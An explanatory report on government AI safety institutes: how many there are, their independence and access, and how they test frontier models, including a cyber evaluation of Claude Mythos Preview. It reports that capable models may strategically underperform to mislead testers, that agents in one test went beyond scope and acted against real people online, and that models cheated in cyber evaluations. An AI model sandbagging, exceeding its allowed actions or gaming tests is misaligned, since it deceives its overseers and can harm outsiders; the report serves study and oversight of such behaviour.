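# How many AI safety institutes exist, and how long it takes to build the capacity to audit AI systems

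## What is an AI safety institute, and what counts as auditing an AI system?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. "AI safety" is a loose term. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing from the UK's House of Commons Library, uses it to cover ways of mitigating the potential risks of AI, and notes that people still disagree about what those risks are and how likely they are. The institutes' official names vary and sometimes change. The UK founded the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

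*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examines the three earliest institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three were part of a government, relied mainly on technical specialists, focused on the safety of advanced AI systems rather than AI policy in general, and had no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office has an AI safety unit that does similar work, but the Office also enforces the EU's AI Act. Counts of the institutes differ partly because only looser definitions include the AI Office.

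### Frontier models and their makers' own tests

The institutes mostly study frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The newest models are also the least understood, even by their makers, so a public body that wants to test frontier models has to keep learning how new ones work.

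Developers test their own models, but the UK government argued in 2023 that this was not enough. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered that October, the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that they were competing to build the best models fastest, and that the country should not rely on "them marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave more specific reasons: some tests need very sensitive knowledge that companies do not have, developers' tests follow no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results.

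Brundage and colleagues add that even an honest company has blind spots. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and managers facing a launch date can press safety staff to narrow a test or sign off on it early. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether they softened or withheld a bad finding.

The evidence that outsiders do better is weaker than the argument for it. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the UK and US institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. It is unclear how many of these problems a better-funded internal team would have caught, and some of Brundage's co-authors have an interest in the answer because they work at METR and Apollo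 Research, which assess models themselves. The incentive argument needs less data, because outsiders who can't check a company's results can't tell whether the company is careful or careless.

Brundage and colleagues concede that outsiders, though they may be free of conflicts of interest, often see too little to judge the risk.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The UK developed the idea of a public testing body over about six months. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. In September it renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 26 October Sunak announced that the UK would establish an AI Safety Institute. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

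On 2 November, the second day of the summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records their agreement that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in making sure outside tests happen. The statement is softer than the UK government's press release, which presented the agreement as a move away from leaving responsibility solely with the companies. In the statement, governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and no company accepted a duty to hand over a model. Sunak had invited China to the summit, but it is not among the participants listed for the testing session. The statement also gave the new UK institute its first milestone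 of having a testing process ready for the models due out in 2024.

The US announced an institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It commends the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes" and sets out a shared ambition to link them in an international network. An institution qualifies if it supports safety research, testing "and/or" the writing of guidance, so a body that never tests a model can still qualify. Governments founded the network that November, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

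### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. DSIT's founding paper named four areas for the first ones:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as hacking or biological weapons work
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

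Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it, when the developer can still fix what the testers find. It is an incomplete safeguard because a company may use the model internally for some time before release and may keep changing it after release.

In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. Testing how well a model can hack is an evaluation rather than an audit. Testers give models hacking tasks of different lengths and record which ones they complete. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that the UK institute had found in tests that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024.

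Suppose a developer has published a safety policy promising that once a model can find serious software flaws unaided, the company will tighten security around the model and hold back its release until the safeguards pass a test. Checking whether the company kept that promise is an audit. The auditor would want to know who ran the hacking test, when they ran it, and whether they used the version that customers eventually got. The auditor would also want to know whether the result reached the people who approved the release, whether engineers were already using the model inside the company by then, and whether the extra security exists. Nobody can answer these questions by prompting the model. The hacking test doesn't show whether the company followed its policy either, since a company can ignore its policy while its model is still poor at hacking or keep every promise and build a model that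 is very good at it.

An audit needs a standard, which can be the company's own policy. But a company can easily follow a policy that is vague, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against regulations and the industry's best practice as well. They propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit can give. They also use "evaluation" more broadly than the institutes usually do, to cover the study of organisations as well as models.

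By this definition, the UK did not set up its institute as an auditor. DSIT gave it three functions: evaluating systems, doing research and sharing information. It would not regulate, designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. Three years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the institute's testing but listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the country's framework. Testing and auditing require overlapping skills, since an auditor who cannot run a hacking test is badly placed to judge whether a company ran a good one. But a government can become expert at testing models and still have little experience of inspecting the companies that make them.

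### Black-box and white-box access

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the access the developer grants. With black-box access, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and its internal activity as it works on an answer.

Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, call this distinction pivotal for safety tests. They pair it with the difference between access to a model before and after tuning, the later training in which developers, among other things, teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A tester with access only to the tuned model may measure its refusals and miss what it is able to do. Brundage and colleagues also worry that more capable systems may be more likely to strategically underperform,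 in which case their outputs alone would mislead testers.

Even full white-box access to a model would not be enough for an audit, because the model's weights don't show how the company decided to release it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see records of how the company trains its models, allocates its computing power and makes decisions. Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this confidential. One solution, which Brundage and colleagues borrow from other fields, is to let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

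### Three senses of "independent"

People generally agree that the tester should be independent, but they mean different things by it. They can mean independence from developers, so that the tester has no stake in a model passing, or independence from ministers, so that politicians cannot steer what it tests or publishes. They can also mean that the tester is a separate legal entity with income that no interested party can cut off.

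The UK's AI Security Institute is fairly independent of developers. It lists public funding of £66 million a year, so no AI company pays its wages. But it depends on companies' goodwill to see their models, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that this closeness, however productive, could affect the institutes' impartiality. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit work. This would protect impartiality but slow hiring from the places where many of the experts are.

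The institute is hardly independent of ministers. It began as part of DSIT, and Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, announced its new name at a security conference in Munich and explained the change to the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee ten days later. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business and trade department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). That September the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute therefore has little formal protection if a minister tried to alter a test result, though none of this is evidence that one ever has. Araujo and colleagues think that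 government status also probably helped the early institutes negotiate access to models, and may have given them sensitive information that a private body could not get.

The institute also lacks financial and legal independence, because it is part of government and funded by it. A private audit firm is a separate legal entity that ministers cannot rename, but if the developer it audits pays its fees, the firm has a reason to keep that developer happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors. It would be legally separate from government but still partly dependent on it, because its standards would need final government approval.

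### Audit capacity and the build-up dates

Audit capacity is the people, tools, access and authority needed to carry out audits as often as they are required. Frequency matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers change their systems constantly and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A body that could complete only one audit a year would have little capacity, even if that audit were excellent.

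Technical staff, the employees who design, run or interpret tests, matter most here. Headcounts that also include policy and administrative staff make a body look readier than it is. Tools, which include test software and the computing power to run it, are easier to share than staff. The UK institute gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it. A new institute can download Inspect in its first week, but it still needs people who can interpret the results.

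While companies cooperate, it is easy to mistake an institute's access to models for legal authority. The UK institute has had early access to many leading models, and the think tank CEPA describes it as the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of its Claude Mythos model before release. But it has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, and by 12 October the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation again, after what the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls work with developers and the US government. The institute had the same staff and software throughout, but no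 right to see the models.

Government bodies differ in how much authority they have over AI developers. The EU's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the UK government has proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Inspection powers alone would not let the government stop a release, and the parliamentary committee listed the lack of a power to do so as a separate gap.

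Four facts about each institute make it possible to compare how quickly governments have built this capacity. Together they are the institute's build-up dates, although the last is a number:

- the decision to create it
- the first technical hire
- the first published test of a model
- the latest known number of technical staff

The four build-up dates need to be read with care. An institute may grow out of an earlier team, and in the UK's case counting from the April 2023 taskforce instead of Sunak's October speech adds six months to the build-up. Testers may also work on models privately long before they publish anything, so using the date of the first published test can make an institute look slower than it was. That test marks the start of evaluation rather than auditing, so an institute can have all four dates without ever having audited a company.

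## How many AI safety institutes are there?

At the end of 2026 there were about a dozen AI safety institutes, counting every government-backed body. Two or three of them had published their own test of a frontier model. The Network had ten members, or nine without the EU. If an institute has to be legally separate from a ministry, there may have been none. The organisations called AI safety institutes also do quite different work.

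### Ten members, nine countries

The simplest method is to count the members of the Network, which gives ten. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten.

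The Network's members differ slightly from the governments that planned it. Germany and Italy endorsed the Seoul statement, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief that the Brussels think tank CFG wrote later in 2024. Neither country is in the Network. Kenya is a member but did not endorse the statement.

Sources also disagree about when the Network began. The UK government dates it from its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) puts the launch in Seoul six months earlier, counting the statement of intent as the founding. The US was the first chair. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), it committed $11 million to the Network, but $3.8 million of that was due to come through its foreign aid agency,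 which the Trump administration then largely dismantled. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, 2025) notes that the founders left China out, although China had signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit a year before.

A government could join the Network without having an institute, and Kore and Dhawan put countries that did so in a separate category. Kenya had no institute when it joined, and Australia did not announce one until November 2025, a year after becoming a founding member. The Network therefore started with ten members but fewer than ten institutes.

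Leaving out the EU gives nine national members. This is the right number for counting the countries that take part, and it avoids counting France twice, since the EU's AI Office also covers France. But it omits the only member that can impose sanctions on developers, so it is a poor measure of how much checking governments can do.

### How the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The US institute hosted another meeting of the members in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. After that meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took on the new role of Network Coordinator. The US remained a member, and its institute, CAISI (2026), said in February 2026 that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

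The UK government justified the new name on scientific grounds, saying that the Network's priorities had evolved and that the science of measuring AI had to keep pace with the technology. Narayan, the AI minister, argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK institute, said that evaluation had to be global because companies develop and deploy AI systems globally. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the name no longer includes "safety".

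CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* comes closer to explaining the name change. It describes a move towards rigorous and comparable methods and away from a "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". The regulatory news service MLex highlighted the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), but did not judge the change in its summary.

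Critics of dropping the word had made their case ten months earlier, when the UK renamed its own institute. Kore and Dhawan cite Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, who objected that the institute had removed bias in AI systems from its scope, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who warned that this could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. Their complaint was about one institute's remit, so it applies only partly to the Network, since "measurement" covers tests for bias as well as tests for knowledge of biological weapons. A more serious worry is that the new name leaves the purpose of the measuring open, and governments could become very good at comparing models' scores without agreeing which scores are dangerous.

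On the other hand, the old name no longer described the membership. By December 2025 the UK's institute had "security" in its title, the US one had "standards and innovation", and France's had "evaluation and security". The EU's representative was called the AI Office. There was also a political reason to avoid the word "safety". In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told the Paris AI Action Summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A neutral name probably made it easier for the US to remain a member, but this is a guess, because the public statements give only the scientific reasons.

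Under its new name, the Network had completed its first guidance document by the Seoul meeting. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. This suggests that the change of focus was real, although a network of "safety institutes" could have written the same document.

### Government-backed bodies, inside and outside the Network

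The count is higher if it includes any government-backed body that serves as its government's AI safety institute. This adds China, India and Germany, for a total of thirteen jurisdictions, or twelve if Kenya is excluded because it has no institute. Germany decided to create its institute in June 2026 and opened it at the end of August.

| Jurisdiction | Current name | Announced | Host body | In the Network? | Has it published its own frontier-model tests? |
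|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | October 2023 | Cabinet Office | Yes | Yes |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (name in February 2026) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Industry ministry, with existing research bodies | Yes | Unconfirmed |
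| EU | AI Office | Opened May 2024 | European Commission | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024, from a centre dating from 2022 | Digital Trust Centre | Yes | Borderline |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Opened November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | Group of existing bodies | Yes | Unconfirmed |
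| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Industry department | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Kenya | No institute when it joined | – | – | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Group of existing bodies | No | Unconfirmed |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Group of existing bodies | No | No, but some member organisations run tests |
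| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute | June 2026 | Federal government | No | Unconfirmed |

When the UK government broke up DSIT in July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the UK's institute would move to the Cabinet Office.

The public record shows no working institute in Brazil, Israel or Italy. Brazil announced an institute focused on environmental applications at the Paris summit in February 2025. Kore and Dhawan list Israel among the countries where institutes were emerging, but don't describe what it had set up. Neither Brazil nor Israel had joined the Network by July 2026. Italy endorsed the Seoul statement but had given little detail of any plans when CFG wrote its brief. Including all three would raise the total to sixteen, but it would count announcements and endorsements as if they were working institutes.

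Some institutes that sound insubstantial have done work. France's INESIA is not based in any one organisation, but it wrote a paper for the Network in 2026 on what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power and expertise. Canada's institute wrote another about which details of a test to publish. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

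### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the hardest body to classify. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the other institutes and said it had government support. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people but could not establish which part of the government had given that support. They found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website seemed to exist only in English, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

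CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations. Its eight founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main purpose was to represent China in discussions with other countries' institutes and to advise the government. CnAISDA does no testing itself, whereas the UK and US institutes employ people to test models as well as dealing with their foreign counterparts.

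During 2024 several Chinese groups appeared to be competing to become the national institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. The government avoided having to choose a winner by bringing the main organisations together in a coalition. One of the new bodies, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, works like a safety institute for the city and seems to evaluate Chinese models. China would therefore have at least two institutes if local government ones were counted.

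CnAISDA's member organisations do most of the testing in China. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as a state-backed safety tester. The academy launched a safety benchmark in 2024 and later widened it to cover more of the risks from frontier models. Other members have tested whether models could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had also begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

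It was uncertain whether CnAISDA would last. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from the UK, the US, Singapore and South Korea. The Institute for AI International Governance's account of the workshop, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), describes CnAISDA as "representing China", but the institute co-hosted the event and is not an independent source.

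It would be politically awkward for CnAISDA to join the Network. The US has put one of CnAISDA's founders, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. Other members have been more open to contact. Singapore has worked with the academy on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts China among the few jurisdictions with a dedicated institute, though it questions how much influence CnAISDA has. Listing CnAISDA makes sense if the list is of bodies that represent their countries on AI safety, but the academy with the benchmark would be a better entry for China in a list of bodies that test models.

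### Bodies that have published their own tests

If an institute must have published its own test results on a frontier model to count, only the UK and US institutes clearly qualify. CFG surveyed the field in 2024 and found public evaluations only from the UK institute. The US institute has since published its own, including a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

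Singapore might make a third. CFG credits it with red-teaming a frontier model by 2024, but says in the same brief that public evaluations had come only from the UK. Whether Singapore counts depends on whether red-teaming is enough like a structured test. Several other Network members have taken part in its joint tests, but a country can do that without being able to run a test alone, so many entries in the table are marked "unconfirmed".

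This method probably undercounts the bodies that can test, because institutes have good reasons to keep some results private. The Canadian institute's paper for the Network argues for being as open as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards or ways to get past a model's safeguards. An institute that works mostly on those subjects might publish very little. Still, a published test gives outsiders something to check, which an institute's description of its own work usually does not.

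### Bodies legally separate from a ministry

Few, if any, of the institutes are clearly legal entities in their own right. The UK institute is part of the Cabinet Office, and the US one sits inside an agency of the Commerce Department. The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. France, India and China have spread the work across existing organisations, and those organisations are the separate legal entities.

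A looser rule would count any institute whose host is separate from a ministry. Japan's institute would then qualify, since its host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, is a public corporation with its own legal identity. So would South Korea's, which is hosted by a government-funded research institute, and probably Singapore's, which grew out of a research centre. The total would be about three. But a separate host does not necessarily give an institute control over its budget or appointments.

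An institute's legal form affects more than its independence from ministers. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for setting up the German institute as a GmbH, a limited company, and link this choice to pay and flexibility. If Germany took their advice, its institute could be the first to meet the strict version of the rule.

### Why published totals disagree

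Araujo and colleagues examined three institutes in 2024. CFG described six in detail that year and left out five other signatories of the Seoul statement because they had announced too little. Singer and colleagues counted ten jurisdictions with institutes by February 2025. The Network also has ten members, but the two groups cannot be identical, because Singer and colleagues include India, which has never been a member.

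Renaming causes some of the confusion, because a search for "AI safety institute" will miss the current titles of the British, American and French bodies. The American centre and the Canadian institute also share the abbreviation CAISI. France can easily be counted twice, because CFG's brief lists an AI Evaluation Center that opened in July 2024 under two public research bodies, while later lists have INESIA. Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which dates from June 2022. Dating the institute from the start of its parent body would make it the first in the world, more than a year ahead of the UK's.

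Lists can also include announced institutes long before they open. Kore and Dhawan included Germany in a "second wave" of emerging institutes in 2025, although the German government did not formally decide to create one until 8 June 2026. Even then, Pralle and colleagues described its beginnings as "virtual". dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that it had started work in Berlin by the end of August. Careful lists from 2025, July 2026 and September 2026 could therefore all have treated Germany differently.

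Virtual institutes, which are groups of existing organisations under a shared name, are hard to count. Singer and colleagues put the Canadian, French, Indian and Chinese bodies in this category. Each is one institute if a shared name is enough, but China's is eight if the founding organisations count separately, and none if an institute needs its own staff. Announcing such a group does not by itself add testers, but the group can still be useful because it gives foreign counterparts someone to contact.

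People disagree about whether the EU's AI Office counts as an AI safety institute, because it is also a regulator. CFG argues that it does not, because it has legal powers and a very broad remit, it evolved from existing structures, and the Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute only after its original job of applying the AI Act. Some of these points would also exclude institutes that CFG includes, such as Singapore's, which grew out of an existing body. The Office's broad remit is a better objection, because staff who have to write codes of practice and enforce a law may have little time for testing.

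The Office's legal power is a poor reason to leave it out. If regulators never counted as institutes, the UK's institute would drop off the list as soon as it gained the power to inspect developers, even if the same scientists were still doing the same tests.

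## What do the institutes do when they test a model?

Araujo and colleagues examined the first institutes in October 2024 and found that their work fell into research, standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments. Evaluation was part of all three. Researchers devised tests, people writing standards could build protocols around them, and governments that ran similar tests could compare results. At the time, the US had detailed plans but had published no significant results. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' tests instead.

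These functions still describe the work reasonably well, but more institutes now take part in testing. The US publishes results, and Japan helped lead a joint test in February 2025. The UK institute's research has also expanded beyond evaluation. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI helps run a £27 million research programme on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and stress-tests AI companies' monitoring of their own models.

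### Agreeing on access

Outside the EU, whose AI Office has legal powers over developers, a pre-deployment test generally starts with a voluntary agreement. The UK institute announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes what the institute wants from developers. It covers most of the testing process, though parts of it were aims rather than routine practice, and the institute's methods have since changed.

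The company needs to protect its unreleased model, and the institute needs to protect its test questions, which would lose much of their value if the company trained a model on them. The institute therefore wants guarantees that the company will not log its tests. The institute's staff use one code name for each company and another for each exercise, and only people on a named list can see the material. An institute needs negotiators and information security specialists for this work before testing begins.

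The UK institute asks for both the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safety filters and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task. The testers ask to talk to the company's evaluators and see their results. If the company got a much higher score on a similar test, the institute's set-up may be at fault.

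Developers often grant less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to work. They describe a middle option, grey-box access, which gives testers a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This can make measurements less noisy, but it could also help outsiders work out the model's size and design, which companies guard closely. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for cases such as a very large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the test.

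### Choosing the tasks

The UK institute tries to start from a risk model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to real harm. If the worry is that an AI model could help an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should resemble what an inexperienced person would type, and the institute suggests taking them from recordings of such people using AI. Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a safer task as a substitute and have to show that it is a good one. This work needs specialists in fields such as biology and cyber security, and can also need intelligence about who might attempt an attack.

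Testers can use an existing benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, but many are a poor fit. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, recommends looking through the questions by hand where possible. It also recommends checking whether the best models already score too highly for the benchmark to tell them apart, and whether the questions have leaked into training data.

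Institutes have to do most of this work before the model arrives. The UK's AI Security Institute designs and reviews its experiments in advance, and even drafts the report, then settles the final prompts and settings once it has access. It estimated that building its first sets of tests took thousands of hours. A week-long test therefore depends on much longer preparation, which a new institute has to do itself or borrow from someone else.

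### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers set it up badly. Elicitation means ruling out the second explanation. Testers rewrite the prompt, change the model's settings, fine-tune it, try to get past its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it use tools and correct its mistakes. They also decide how much computing power the model may use on each attempt. This is experimental work for machine learning researchers and engineers, and it has no obvious end point. In 2024 the UK institute wrote that it was still far from being able to claim it had found what a determined, capable user could get out of a model.

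Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on 50 questions and then report its score on the same 50, the score partly reflects their adjustments. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and holding back the remaining 20–30% until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, since an evaluator with a very large set can tune on a smaller share.

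### Running and scoring the test

The UK institute runs its tests with Inspect, software it made public in spring 2024. Researchers use Inspect to set up a task with several steps, run it on different models, score the answers and keep a complete log. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and the non-profit evaluator METR built its testing platform on it. The UK institute has an interest in publicising such cases, but Apollo's decision to drop a working framework is stronger evidence of Inspect's usefulness than a testimonial would be.

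A testing team that uses Inspect also needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to control and record its use of companies' models, and enough computing power to host open models itself. The UK institute spent two years building these systems and published a guide to them in June 2026 so that others would not have to start from nothing.

Containment became more pressing the following month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents went beyond the scope of a cyber test in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. It found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm. It decided to monitor tests as they run and to require staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

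Some tasks are easy to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden item, and software can check whether it succeeded. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so subject experts write a marking scheme, another AI model applies it, and human experts mark a sample to check the AI marker. Testers often compare the result with what people can do, so they have to recruit suitable people and decide how long they get and whether they can use the internet. This comparison becomes less useful once models overtake the experts. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute was reporting that models did better than PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions.

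Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a low score may result from a misunderstood instruction or a broken tool, and a high one from cheating, such as looking up the answer online. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Software can search thousands of transcripts for suspicious behaviour, but people still need to check a sample of what it flags.

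### Reporting, and how long it all takes

The institute aims to report to the developer before release. It has to explain enough for the company to trust and act on the findings without giving away its full method. It publishes some of its results afterwards. For example, the UK and US institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Publishing requires staff who can write for ministers and the public as well as for other researchers.

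In October 2024 the UK institute was piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result triggers a more intensive test.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailor the elicitation by hand, develop new attacks on safeguards, bring in some experts | 1–2 weeks |
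| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes study whether it helps people with a task | Several weeks |

The time available can be shorter than any of these. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. By the institute's own estimates, that is long enough to run automated tests but probably too short to follow up a surprising result properly. In 2024, the institute was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but it did not yet know how similar the two would have to be.

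### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the same month. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. In one, expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, the model succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. It could use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each run. Before April 2025, no model had completed any challenge at that level.

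Such challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack combines many of them. The institute therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

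The range was an easier target than most real companies because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

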